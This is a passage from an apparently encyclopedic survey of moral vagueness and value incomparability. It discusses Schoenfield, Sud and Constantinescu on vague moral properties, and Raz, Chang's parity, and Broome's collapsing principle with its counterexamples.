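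Schoenfield hopes to use her conclusion to answer Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander's objection to theories that forbid harming one person for the benefit of others unless enough is at stake. They argued that such theories need a threshold, and that any threshold would be arbitrary. Schoenfield replies that if moral vagueness is ontic, it isn't clear that there will be a threshold. On Barnes and Williams's theory there still is one. But a threshold seems arbitrary mainly because one number seems to have been singled out from its neighbours for no reason, and on their theory it is unsettled which number is the threshold.

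### Many exact kinds of wrongness

Sud tries to show that a realist can hold both that "wrong" is a stable word and that its vagueness is purely semantic. It is unsettled whether "bald" means having fewer than 50,000 hairs or having fewer than 49,999. If "wrong" is vague in the same way, Sud admits, there must be very many exact moral properties that it could mean, which he calls wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on. Either all of them are fundamental, or they all derive from a few fundamental moral properties that nobody has discovered yet. Sud grants that neither option may be attractive, but says that every realist who gives a semantic account has to accept one of them.

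Sud then explains that reference magnetism failed because it lets the way people apply a word partly determine its meaning. When several properties are otherwise equally good candidates for that meaning, the slightest change in usage decides between them. Following the philosopher Robert Williams, Sud proposes that the inference from "That was wrong" to blaming whoever did it fixes the meaning of "wrong", and that how people apply the word plays no part. The twins who are relaxed about arms make the same inference, so they mean the same thing by it.

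Suppose that "wrong" could refer to either of two properties, wrong₁ and wrong₂, and that taking an arm to save five people is wrong₁ but not wrong₂. Sud finds it incredible that blaming people for acts with one of these properties is determinately more rational than blaming them for acts with the other. Perhaps the two are equally rational. Or perhaps "blame" and "rational" are too vague for there to be a determinate answer, just as the name "Kilimanjaro" would be vague if it were unclear exactly which mass of rock someone had pointed at when first naming it. Either way, "wrong" is vague, and because a change in how people apply the word doesn't affect its reference, no such change can settle which property it refers to.

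Schoenfield meant her argument about conceptual roles to show that a view like this makes the vagueness ontic. Sud replies that her test is too easy to pass. Someone could invent the words "elecuark" and "quarton" and stipulate that one means being an electron and the other being a quark, without saying which is which. These words refer only to fundamental properties, and they are vague, but nobody would conclude that physics is vague. So the test should consider only languages whose words have definite referents, even if no human could speak them. Such a language could have a separate word for each of the exact wrongnesses, and every sentence in it about the father would be determinately true or false.

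This seems right about the test. The English word "wrong" may be vague because of its connection with blame, but words in a perfect language needn't get their meanings in the same way. Abasnezhad (2019) similarly objects, in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, that Schoenfield's argument presupposes what is in dispute, that the vagueness of ordinary moral words persists in the perfect language.

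But Sud shows only that his combination of views is consistent. For example, it includes the claim that the vagueness of "rational" is linguistic, which he doesn't argue for. He doesn't need to, since he is rebutting an argument.

It is less clear that a realist should want what Sud offers. Suppose the father asks whether he may look away for 35 seconds and learns that doing so would be wrong₁ but not wrong₂. No further moral fact settles which of these he should care about. Yet people who believe that wrongness is part of the structure of the world usually think of it as one thing, and as the thing to avoid. Sud could answer that it hardly matters which property the father attends to. He suggests that ideal speakers might blame people very slightly more for acts that are wrong₂ than for acts that are wrong₁, which fits Hawthorne's idea that nothing important changes suddenly at a moral boundary.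 But this answer makes the existence of many wrongnesses less troubling only by making each of them less important.

### Would a survey settle anything?

Other critics of Schoenfield defend the shifty view against the case of the linguistic anthropologist. Abasnezhad argues that the survey couldn't tell Cheryl whether her abortion is permissible if the case is borderline. If John is borderline tall, learning that he is 177.65746 centimetres tall doesn't settle whether he is tall, and neither does learning how people talk. If the survey did show that most people apply "permissible" to an abortion at 150 days, then the case was never borderline, and Cheryl just didn't know her own language very well, like someone who agonises over whether a man of 195 centimetres is tall. It is also vague how large a majority would be enough.

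Hawthorne also denied that the anthropologist's folders would help Cheryl, but because he thinks there may be an answer that they don't reveal, whereas Abasnezhad holds that a borderline case has no answer. Abasnezhad claims only to have answered Schoenfield's objection, and leaves it to others to develop a shifty account that makes sense of how realists deliberate.

The reply works for cases that stay borderline after the survey. But in Schoenfield's story the data do settle the matter, and Schoenfield finds it absurd that Cheryl should be relieved. If Abasnezhad says that Cheryl was merely unsure how to use a word, that doesn't describe what kept her awake. And if the survey had found her neighbours evenly split, the shifty view would let her conclude that her question has no answer. Learning this from a survey seems no less strange than learning that the answer is yes.

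Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, tries to supply the missing account. Wen holds that usage contributes to what "permissible" refers to without determining it, much as human activity contributes to global warming without giving people control over the temperature. Wen takes the mechanism from Gareth Evans's work on names. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to the island, allegedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors. Evans explained such changes by supposing that speakers associate a name with a collection of information. When enough of the dominant information fits something else, the name changes its reference. According to Wen, people likewise add to a collection associated with "permissible" whenever they judge that it applies to a 30-second glance or to an abortion at 150 days. At some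 point the reference may shift, and no speaker can predict when or to what.

Wen answers Schoenfield by appealing to the lack of control, but Schoenfield wasn't worried about control. A realist objects to the idea that how Cheryl's neighbours talk has any bearing on which boundary she should respect, and that objection applies even if the neighbours can't control the process.

Another difficulty arises if the collection becomes so muddled that nothing fits it. Wen accepts that "permissible" might then refer to nothing, and welcomes the result as an example of sentences that are neither true nor false. But "He may look away for one second" would then lack a truth value too, even though a one-second glance is clearly permissible and not a borderline case.

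Wen concedes that the account will probably be a problem for robust realists, and suggests that they might settle for minimal realism. For a minimal realist, "It is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "Genocide is wrong".

### A dilemma for non-naturalists

Realists often use vagueness to explain moral disagreement. Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit both suggested that some disagreements may persist because the questions have no determinate answer. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, argues that non-naturalists such as Shafer-Landau can't use this explanation without giving up something central to their view. Non-naturalists hold that moral properties don't depend on anyone's mind and can't be reduced to natural properties. They also hold that two situations can't differ morally without differing in their natural properties, and that moral facts by themselves give people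 reasons.

His example is Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend the weekend with his family. Ben, an unstable patient, calls in distress. It is clearly permissible for Abe to leave home to see Ben for an hour, and clearly impermissible to stay for eight. Suppose two hours is a borderline case. Is permissibility itself vague, or is it an exact property?

Suppose permissibility is a vague property. One explanation is Stewart Shapiro's view that competent speakers decide borderline cases by their own judgements. A non-naturalist can't accept that about morality, because it would make some moral facts depend on people's minds. Another explanation is that a vague property covers a range of exact ones, with no fixed limits, as blue covers many exact shades. Being blue then amounts to having one or another of those shades. If the exact properties in the moral case are natural, permissibility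 likewise amounts to having one or another of them, so it looks reducible to natural properties. Constantinescu admits that non-naturalists have a good answer, which is that the exact properties might themselves be moral and irreducible.

One candidate for an exact moral property is being courageous in precisely the way Carrie was when she risked her life to save a drowning baby. This property has something in common with the one Dana had when she defended a friend from attackers, but it is hard to say what without appealing to the general, vague property of courage. Another possibility is that there are many slightly different properties of permissibility, and it is unsettled which of them the word refers to. Constantinescu calls this a "luxuriant metaphysics" and asks non-naturalists to explain it. Sud, writing five years later, told realists to accept it. The remaining possibility is a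 single exact property whose boundary nobody can know, but Constantinescu doubts that a fact of that kind could give Abe a reason to go home.

The argument about reduction is weaker than the rest. If the range of blue has no fixed limits, then blue doesn't reduce to any particular list of shades, and the same would be true of permissibility. The objection to many permissibilities is mostly that they are odd, and non-naturalists already face that objection to their properties. Still, Constantinescu has shown that they can't appeal to vagueness without further explanation. Someone who says that people disagree about Abe's second hour because there is no answer has to explain what permissibility is like if it leaves that hour undecided.

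### What each view must say about the borderline zone

Every robust realist faces roughly the same choice. She can say that morality leaves the father's 35 seconds unsettled, or that there are many exact moral properties and English doesn't single one out. If she accepts neither, she has to believe in a hidden boundary.

Naturalistic realists may find the first two easier to accept. One of them, Richard Boyd, thinks that goodness is a cluster of things that serve human needs, and that it resembles a biological species. Evolution guarantees intermediate populations between an old species and a new one, so a biologist who drew an exact line between the two would misrepresent how species arise. On this view, it is no more surprising that some acts are borderline cases of goodness than that Jasmine is a borderline orangutan. Dougherty classes this as a semantic explanation. But if no legitimate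 refinement of our words could remove the indeterminacy, it looks much like what Schoenfield calls ontic vagueness. A minimal realist can more easily avoid the issue, because she doesn't think that moral truths need metaphysical support. She can say that it is neither true nor false that the father may look away for 35 seconds, and offer no further explanation. Wen notes that she may then have trouble explaining why moral truth isn't subjective.

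Some philosophers think that people's attitudes create moral facts. They can accept that facts about people might bear on Cheryl's question, but the relevant facts would be about what people want or approve of, and perhaps only about what they would want under better conditions. In Lewis's theory, something is valuable to you if you would desire to desire it when you were fully informed and could imagine it vividly. If that desire would be vague, so is the value. Dougherty thinks this idea has some promise but that nobody has worked it out. The best-developed theory of vague attitudes, Stephen Schiffer's, is about belief. According to Schiffer, someone looking at a borderline bald man has a special kind of partial belief that he is bald, without believing outright that he is or that he isn't. A theory of value would need a similar account of desire or disapproval.

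Expressivists face a similar problem. They hold that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval rather than describing a moral fact. They must therefore explain what attitude she expresses when she calls a 35-second glance a borderline case. Wen reports that Nicholas Baima argued in 2014 that expressivists cannot explain moral vagueness, while philosophers who take moral judgements to be beliefs can.

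Constantinescu is more hopeful, and his paper of the same year begins to answer the question, though he wasn't replying to Baima. He suggests that the attitude is ambivalence. Abe feels pulled both by Ben's distress and by the promise to his family, and he should, because both considerations are legitimate. This would explain why it seems wrong to settle borderline moral cases by decree. If a committee announced that therapists may spend exactly 118 minutes with a patient at the weekend, it would be ignoring the conflict that made the case hard. Ambivalence would also explain why people criticise those who make up their minds too quickly.

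Constantinescu says that the full story would have to be much more elaborate. Among other things, it would have to distinguish cases that have no answer from cases where someone can't find it. Carla, who couldn't decide about the father's thirty seconds, feels pulled both ways but hasn't concluded that there is no right answer. Dev has concluded that, and he may not feel torn at all. An expressivist who wants to say that some moral questions are indeterminate needs an attitude that Dev has and Carla lacks. Ambivalence doesn't seem to be that attitude, since Carla has it and Dev may not.

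## The view that some options are neither better, worse nor equal

A person pulled both ways, as Abe is by his patient and his family, may face options that are good in such different ways that neither is better. Joseph Raz's choice between a career in law and one playing the clarinet seemed to be like this. But if neither career is better, they might be equally good, in which case the person may as well toss a coin. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that they aren't equally good.

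### Five hundred dollars

Suppose a law firm has offered Nina $90,000 a year and an orchestra has offered her $40,000. She has considered everything that matters to her in a career, and she judges that neither is better. The firm then raises its offer by $500 and changes nothing else, so the law career is now slightly better than it was. If law and music had been equally good, the raise would have made law the better career. But Nina still doesn't think law is better, so the two careers weren't equally good before the raise.

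Let L be the original law career, L+ the same career with the extra $500, and M the career in music. The argument is then:

1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
4. If L and M were equally good, anything better than L would be better than M.
5. So L and M are not equally good. (From 2, 3 and 4.)
6. So L is not better than M, not worse than M, and not equally good. (From 1 and 5.)

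Chang (2002) named the argument in *The Possibility of Parity* and credits it to Ronald de Sousa, who published a version about preferences in 1974. Her own example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy, with a raise of $1,000. Chang insists that all the steps compare the options in the same respect, here how good they are as careers. That respect may be just a list of everything that matters in a career.

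Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to moral requirements. Regina, who met a stranger in need on her way to a party, may find that neither her promise to her friend nor the stranger's need gives her the stronger duty. If her friend had also baked a cake for her, Regina would have slightly more reason to go to the party, but she might be no closer to knowing what to do.

Epistemicists believe that one career is better or that the two are exactly equal, though perhaps nobody can tell which. If one is better, premise 1 is false. If they are exactly equal, premise 3 is false, and Nina has failed to notice that $500 made one career better than the other. Philosophers who think "better" is vague can say that premises 1 and 3 are neither true nor false.

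Hsieh has explored another possibility, that some values only sort things into clumps, as a teacher sorts essays into As and Bs. If goodness as a career works this way, L, L+ and M may all belong to one clump and be equally good. Premise 2 would then be false, although it is hard to believe that a job with higher pay is no better than an otherwise identical one.

Raz accepts the whole argument. Under his definition of incomparability, step 6 just means that L and M are incomparable. Chang also accepts step 6, but she rejects his definition because it leaves no room for parity.

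### Could Nina simply not know?

In a 1989 objection to Raz, Donald Regan questioned how someone in Nina's position can be sure that neither career is better. Such different careers are hard to compare, so perhaps she can only conclude that she is uncertain.

Chang begins her reply with comparisons on which a person is her own authority. Someone tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. The taster isn't missing any information, and a sceptic would have to say that she can never know which drink she finds tastier. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the taster's memory of the coffee might fade before she finished the tea. Chang answers that the example could use two dresses instead, which a person can see side by side.

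An epistemicist can accept all this about tastes and deny that we can learn much about careers from it, because Nina's judgement doesn't make it true that neither career is better. So Chang also imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Aye and Bea, by asking whose writings show more philosophical talent. After reading everything, arguing and consulting experts around the world, the committee members conclude that neither candidate's work shows more. Chang says they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not merely a lack of evidence for a different one. Epistemicists have to say that the committee is wrong, and to explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

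Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, adds that people don't need knowledge to make decisions. If you wonder on the way to work whether you left the kitchen lights on, you may be confident enough that you turned them off to make going back irrational. You would need much more confidence if you were wondering whether you had left your baby in the car. Similarly, Nina can be confident enough that neither career is better, though Chang admits that this is harder when more is at stake.

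The drinks example is the best evidence here that the three relations can all fail to hold, and the committee example is less convincing. Dworkin would say that the committee's members are entitled to be undecided until they have an argument that neither candidate is better. An epistemicist can also explain why they found no argument for either candidate. If Aye is only slightly better, even excellent judges may be unable to tell.

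Chang has another argument, which doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. It uses a series of law careers that are exactly like Nina's except for the salary, which rises a dollar at a time. Law is worse than music at the lowest salary and better at the highest. Chang finds it plausible that one dollar could never turn a career that is worse than music into one that is better. If so, there must be some salary in between at which law is neither better nor worse. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, say $90,000, then law would be better than music with 50 cents more and worse with 50 cents less. One dollar would then take law from worse to better, which Chang's premise rules out. The same reasoning applies to every salary, so the careers can't be equal at any of them.

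In the amputation series, repeating the claim that one more life can't make a difference led to an absurd conclusion. Repeating Chang's premise doesn't, because law can go from worse than music to better through a range in which it is neither. But epistemicists will deny the premise. They already believe that one more life can make it permissible to take someone's arm, so they will have little more trouble believing that one more dollar can make law better than music.

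### Raz's reading

Raz thinks that no comparison holds between the two careers, and that reason permits Nina to choose either. On his view, it is false that law is better, that music is better, or that they are equally good. He distinguishes this from what he calls the indeterminacy of value, in which such claims are neither true nor false, and which he attributes to the indeterminacy of language. Someone who reasoned perfectly could know that all three claims about law and music are false and still have nothing to settle which career to choose.

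Raz also has an argument for incomparability that doesn't depend on small improvements. He says that people who are offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month typically feel indignant, partly because they judge that companionship and money can't be compared. He thinks that only people who make this judgement are capable of companionship. But he doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that Raz's argument seems to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

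If reason permits either option, how can someone choose one rationally? Raz's example is a choice between a pear and a banana that are incomparable. In *Hard Choices*, Chang reports his view that wanting the pear is not a reason that counts when you compare the two, but can still make choosing it rational. She replies that if wanting the pear matters to the choice from the start, you have already taken it into account and can't count it again to break the deadlock, and that if it doesn't, letting it decide switches you to a different choice, in which what you want is relevant and the pear is better.

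Chang also argues that each relation between options calls for its own response. If one option is better, you should choose it, and if they are equally good, you may pick either. If the options can't be compared, she thinks you can only "plump" for one, which means selecting it without guidance from reason. Her example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who has to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. Sartre held that no reasons or values exist before the young man chooses. But Chang thinks that people choose careers and spouses as rational agents, so incomparability can't be what makes those choices hard.

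A defender of Raz can reply that rational choice doesn't require a comparison. On one reading that Chang considers, Raz thinks that choosing an option is rational as long as there is a reason for it and no overall reason against it. Nina has good reasons to become a clarinettist, such as her love of playing, and nothing shows that law would be better. Chang answers that when two options are equal, "not worse" is a judgment based on reasons, but when they are incomparable, it only means that reasons support no judgment about how they compare. This is a real difference, but it is less clear why it would stop Nina's choice from being rational. Her reasons for playing the clarinet are as good as they would be if she had never heard of the law firm.

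### A fourth way to compare

Chang argues that philosophers have overlooked a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equal". She imagines a community that recognises only "better" and "worse". One member is baffled when a stranger says that the fish they have each caught are equally good, because he thinks that two fish can't be compared if neither is better. It seems natural to say that he is mistaken about comparison, and isn't just using the word "comparable" differently. Chang thinks that people who recognise only three relations may be making the same kind of mistake. The story shows only that a fourth relation isn't ruled out by definition.

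Chang describes the relation in terms of whether the difference in value between two things favours one of them and whether it is greater than zero.

| Relation between A and B | Does the difference favour one? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | yes, A | yes |
| A and B are equally good | no | no |
| A and B are on a par | no | yes |

If A and B are incomparable in Chang's sense, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. Things are typically on a par when they are very different but "in the same neighbourhood" of value. For Nina, law offers security and music offers something very different, but both would be good careers.

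A difference that favours neither side seems strange, and Chang thinks this is because people picture values as weights. Any nonzero difference in weight tips the scales towards one side. She sees no reason to expect justice or beauty to work like this.

Parity also differs from equality. Two things that are equal to a third are equal to each other, but L and L+ are both on a par with M even though L+ is better than L.

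Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we can't explain parity by giving each option a range of values instead of a single value and counting two options as on a par if their ranges overlap. One difficulty is that a slightly improved option can have a range that overlaps with the original's. Suppose law covers the range from 60 to 80 on some scale and the extra $500 moves it to 61 to 81. The better-paid job would then be on a par with the original instead of better.

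Wlodek Rabinowicz avoids this result by holding that one thing is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. Nina must then prefer L+ to L, but she may prefer music to both or both to music. Chang notes that Rabinowicz relies on a disputed theory of value, on which a thing's value consists in the attitudes it is fitting to have towards it. His account also makes parity look rather like what Raz believed in, since Raz too thought that Nina may rationally choose either option.

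Derek Parfit had a related idea. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he denied that either Proust or Keats must have been the greater writer if they were not exactly equally great, since he thought no such precise truth was possible. He later called such comparisons imprecise. When two pains differ greatly in both length and intensity, for example, there is no exact truth about how much worse one of them is. In conversation he sometimes listed six relations, the precise and imprecise versions of "better", "worse" and "equally good". Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, agrees that one thing can be much better than another even if no unit measures the difference. But she argues that "imprecisely equal" can't be a kind of equality. Whatever is imprecisely better is still better, whereas two things can both be imprecisely equal to a third without being equal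 to each other, as L and L+ might be to M. She concludes that Parfit had found a fourth relation and should have called it parity. Her conclusion assumes that he meant to keep to the usual three, and she admits that her evidence for this is mostly circumstantial.

### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

So far Chang has argued only that parity is possible. Her "chaining argument" is meant to show that some options really are comparable even though none of the three usual relations holds between them. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and that they weren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single aspect of creativity, and the last is a terrible sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is certainly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. Chang finds it hard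 to believe that one small improvement in a single respect could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the one above him, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth.

Chang acknowledges that the principle about small improvements has exceptions. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one situation is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. You and I have 10 and 9 units of well-being in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another. The situations are incomparable because each of us does better in a different one. But if your well-being in the second rises from 9 to 10, the second becomes better than the first, so a small change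 in a single respect has made them comparable. Chang therefore limits her principle to cases in which the relevant considerations can be traded off against each other. This limit helps Raz's side, because people who think that law and music are incomparable may also doubt that a lawyer's security can be traded off against a musician's pleasure in playing.

Large changes can also bring in new considerations. Chang imagines increasing a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, which was the average income of the richest 1 per cent of American households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, and this might matter in a new way when we compare her career with hang gliding. The steps would then no longer be small changes in a single respect. Chang answers that she needs only one series without this problem, and she thinks the series of sculptors is one.

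*Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) compares the chaining argument with the sorites argument that a millionaire isn't rich because one more pound never makes anyone rich. The sorites argument goes wrong because "rich" is vague, and the chaining argument might go wrong in the same way if "comparable with Mozart" is vague too.

Chang recognised this problem. She suggested that comparability doesn't come in degrees, but she didn't consider this decisive. Her main defence was that the comparison between Mozart and Michelangelo is not a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative".

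Elson replies that the vagueness could be elsewhere in the series. Michelangelo might be clearly incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi clearly worse than Mozart, while some of the sculptors between them are borderline cases of being comparable with Mozart. Chang's defence is about Michelangelo, so it doesn't rule this out. If there are such sculptors, it will seem obvious that one small improvement can't turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, just as it seems obvious that one pound can't make someone rich.

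If "comparable with Mozart" instead has an exact boundary, then some sculptor is comparable with Mozart although the next one up is not, and Chang's principle is false. Someone who believes in this boundary would have no reason to accept the principle, and a proof of the principle would refute their view without the example of the sculptors.

Elson doesn't claim to have shown that parity doesn't exist, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. We know that the argument about wealth goes wrong somewhere because we know that millionaires are rich, but nobody can simply assume that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Still, if Elson is right, the series gives people who think the two artists are incomparable no reason to change their minds.

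Chang can still fairly ask why anyone would call two creative geniuses incomparable when they are clearly at a similar level of creativity. Defenders of Raz's view can reply that although Mozart and Michelangelo were both far more creative than Talentlessi, this shows only how each compares with Talentlessi, not how they compare with each other.

### Settling it with a coin

John Broome and others resist parity in another way, by holding that Nina's careers are a borderline case of "better". Chang replies that people react differently to borderline cases than to cases like Nina's. Someone looking at Herbert, who is borderline bald, is as willing to call him bald as to call him not bald. The committee members, however, are inclined to say that Aye is not more talented than Bea and have no inclination to say that she is.

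Chang puts more weight on how a case can be settled. Suppose Jack has to sort things into two piles by whether a word applies to them, and nothing else depends on the result. Herbert is a borderline case of "bald", and Jack knows everything relevant about his hair. If Jack tosses a coin and puts Herbert in the "bald" pile, he has done nothing wrong, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. Now suppose Jack has to say whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people very happy. He can't settle this with a coin, and if Jill gives the opposite answer, they have something to argue about. Chang also argues in *Hard Choices* that if it were indeterminate what Nina should do, it would be rational for her to settle the matter arbitrarily, and that this would leave out what makes the choice hard.

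This shows a difference between "morally better" and "bald", but it less clearly shows one between hard comparisons and vagueness. A surgeon can't toss a coin to settle whether 500 lives are enough to justify taking someone's arm, even though the amputations form a sorites series. Constantinescu's committee, which decreed how long therapists may spend with a patient at the weekend, seemed to be missing the point in the same way. Chang says that if some borderline cases are always open to argument, philosophers who believe in them need to explain that kind of vagueness. Sud's account of why Regina can't drop her question is part of such an explanation.

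### Creating a reason

If law and music are on a par, Chang thinks Nina can create a reason to choose one of them. Most of our reasons are what Chang calls "given" reasons, which come from facts that don't depend on our will. When a person's given reasons are on a par, she can commit herself to some feature of one option, and the commitment gives her a new, "will-based" reason to choose it. If Nina commits to making music with other people, for example, she may then have more reason overall to join the orchestra.

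Unlike a promise, a commitment in this sense doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and it can end at any time. Someone who commits to building a life with George can find a moment later that she can't put herself behind his needs any more. Commitment is also optional. Nina could drift into law because it is the safest path or would please her parents, without standing for either of these things. Chang, who remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters", thinks that drifting is rational too, since it doesn't go against Nina's given reasons. Whether she commits or drifts, Nina helps to make herself the person she is.

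But if nothing favours music over law, nothing seems to favour committing to music over committing to law, so the commitment looks as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Chang concedes that the idea of creating reasons "may seem strange", but defends it by appealing to freedom. If all our reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean finding out what we have reason to do and doing it. As Kant saw, this would make us slaves to our reasons. Some of Kant's followers go too far and say that all reasons come from the will, which makes it hard to explain why we can't give ourselves reasons to maim and murder. On Chang's view, our given reasons limit which reasons we can create, so Nina can't make it rational to choose a clearly worse career.

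This answers the worry that people could create any reasons they liked, but not the question why Nina should commit to music rather than law. Chang could say that Nina needs no earlier reason, because the commitment is the source of the reason. But then Chang faces her own objection to Raz, that someone who chooses the pear because he wants it either counts his desire twice or changes the choice. When Nina commits to making music with other people, she too counts twice something that already made music attractive. Chang says that this reason is new because it has a new source, Nina's will, but Raz could try to say the same about the desire for the pear. Anders Herlitz raises a different objection, that two-stage accounts like Chang's can allow a person to lose out through a series of choices.

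If Chang is right, two people in Nina's position could know the same facts, make no mistakes, and still end up with most reason to choose different careers. Before they committed, there would be no fact about which career either had most reason to choose, so neither could find one by thinking longer.

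## The view that incomparability is only vagueness

Raz and Chang disagree about whether Nina's careers are comparable, but they agree that law isn't better than music, that music isn't better than law, and that the two aren't equally good. John Broome rejects all three denials. He thinks it is unsettled, rather than false, that law is better than music, just as it is unsettled whether Herbert is bald. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome (2022) calls two things "incommensurate" if neither is determinately better and they aren't determinately equally good. This definition leaves the reason open, and he argues that the reason is always vagueness.

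### A reddish orange

Broome starts with colours, because he thinks the question concerns comparative words in general and not only "better". He compares a certain reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red at the top to a bluish purple at the bottom. Colours near the top are redder than the orange and colours near the bottom aren't, with borderline cases of "redder than the orange" in between. The purples are *less* red than the orange and pure red isn't, and there are borderline cases of "less red than the orange" in between too.

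So there are two borderline zones, and everything depends on how they line up. If they coincide, each colour in the middle is a borderline case of being redder than the orange and also of being less red. Broome calls this soft incommensurateness, and it is nothing more than vagueness. If the zones don't touch, there is a gap between them. A colour in the gap is determinately not redder than the orange, determinately not less red, and determinately not equally red. Broome calls this hard incommensurateness. It isn't vagueness, because nothing about the comparison is unsettled. (The zones could also partly overlap, which would leave no gap.)

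Raz and Chang both believe that some careers are hard cases in this sense. Keep Nina's job in the orchestra fixed, and line up law careers that differ only in salary. If the gap has blurred edges, the line looks like this:

| Law career | Better than music? | Worse than music? |
|---|---|---|
| Very high salary | yes | no |
| High salary | borderline | no |
| Middling salary | no | no |
| Low salary | no | borderline |
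| Very low salary | no | yes |

If the incommensurateness is soft and the zones coincide, the three middle rows merge into one, with "borderline" in both columns.

### The collapsing principle

The law career with a high salary is in an odd position. It is determinately not worse than music, and it may or may not count as better. So it has an advantage over music, and one might expect any advantage to be enough to make it better. In the 1990s Broome turned this thought into what he called the collapsing principle:

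*If X is determinately not better than Y, but Y is not determinately not better than X, then Y is determinately better than X.*

He meant it to hold for every comparative, so "redder" or "heavier" could replace "better". If it is true, hard cases with blurred edges can't exist:

1. Suppose that some law careers are determinately neither better nor worse than music, nor equally good.
2. Since no single dollar takes a career out of this group, the group has a blurred upper edge. At that edge is a career that is either in the group or better than music, and it is borderline which.
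3. This career is determinately not worse than music, and it is not determinately not better.
4. By the collapsing principle, it is determinately better than music.
5. So it wasn't a borderline case. The same goes for every other career at the edge, which contradicts step 2.

In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson presents the argument by comparing a philosophy job with a range of banking jobs that pay from $10,000 to $1 million. Someone who believes that some of the banking jobs are incomparable with the philosophy job can escape the argument by saying that this group has exact boundaries, so that one more dollar takes a banking job from incomparable with the philosophy job to better than it. Elson and Broome both find this implausible, but an epistemicist already believes in exact boundaries and would not be troubled by it. Elson notes that if epistemicism is right, the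 collapsing principle is empty or trivial, at least as Broome first stated it, in terms of what is true, false or neither. So the argument has no force against someone who believes in both hidden boundaries and incomparable careers.

### Large countries and a bronze statue

In 2004, Erik Carlson proposed a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Alf and Beth are evenly matched as philosophers, except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. If it is unsettled whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher, then Alf is determinately not worse than Beth, but it is borderline whether he is better. The principle wrongly implies that he is determinately better. Broome replied that Carlson had assumed the kind of indefiniteness that the principle rules out. Constantinescu suggested in 2012 that the principle should apply only where it is settled which features count.

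Elson found an example where neither reply works. When he plans a holiday, he prefers large countries to ones that aren't, but he doesn't care how large they are, so Russia's extra size gives him no reason to prefer it to the United States. Suppose that China, France and Ireland are equally good destinations in every other way. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is borderline.

A single borderline-large country, such as France, is enough for the collapsing principle to imply a contradiction. Ireland is determinately not a better destination than France, but France may be better than Ireland, depending on whether it counts as large. By the principle, France is therefore determinately better. That requires France to be determinately large, because the two countries are equally good destinations on any precisification of "large" that excludes France. Similarly, France is determinately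 not better than China, but China may be better than France, so by the principle China is determinately better. That requires France to be determinately *not* large.

In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), Gustafsson denied that the principle rules out borderline cases but argued that it was implausible anyway. Broome thinks Gustafsson overlooked the step about precisifications. In 2022, Broome conceded that Elson was right and that the principle isn't true of every comparative.

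Broome still thinks the principle may hold in common cases, because Elson's example depends on a highly contrived preference, on which no country that isn't large is ever better than another that isn't large. Broome knows of no natural property that works like this. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample that uses the word "heavier". Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown on to a bronze statue, and it is unsettled whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The old bronze is determinately not heavier than the statue, and the statue is determinately not heavier than the old bronze and the crown together. Applied twice, the principle implies that the statue is heavier than the old bronze but lighter than the old bronze plus the crown. So only some of the crown would be part of the statue, which is certainly false. "Heavier" is hardly a contrived word,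 although Broome could point out that the vagueness comes from what counts as the statue and not from the comparison.

Neither example is itself a case of hard incommensurateness. The only countries that are determinately neither better nor worse than France for Elson are those of exactly the same size, and they are equally good. This suggests a repair. Carlson in 2013, and then Andersson and Herlitz (2018), in *A More Plausible Collapsing Principle*, considered a weaker principle:

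*If X is determinately not better than Y, but Y is not determinately not better than X, then Y is determinately either better than X or equally good.*

France passes this test, since on every precisification of "large" it is better than Ireland or equally good. But Nina's law career with a high salary fails it, because on some precisifications it isn't better than music and, according to Raz and Chang, isn't equally good either. So the weaker principle also rules out hard cases with vague boundaries.

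Broome rejects the weaker principle, even though it might seem to give him everything he wanted. He finds nothing attractive about it in its own right, and he reports that Carlson agrees but Andersson and Herlitz don't. Broome seems right to reject it. The original principle was appealing because any advantage seemed enough to make one thing better than another, and Elson's example shows that it isn't always enough. That leaves the claim that something which is not worse, and may be better, must be at least as good, which is just what people who believe in hard cases deny.

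### Gradation

Broome's remaining formal argument concerns the middle of the range, where each colour is a little redder than the one below it. Intuitively, each also compares a little better with the orange.

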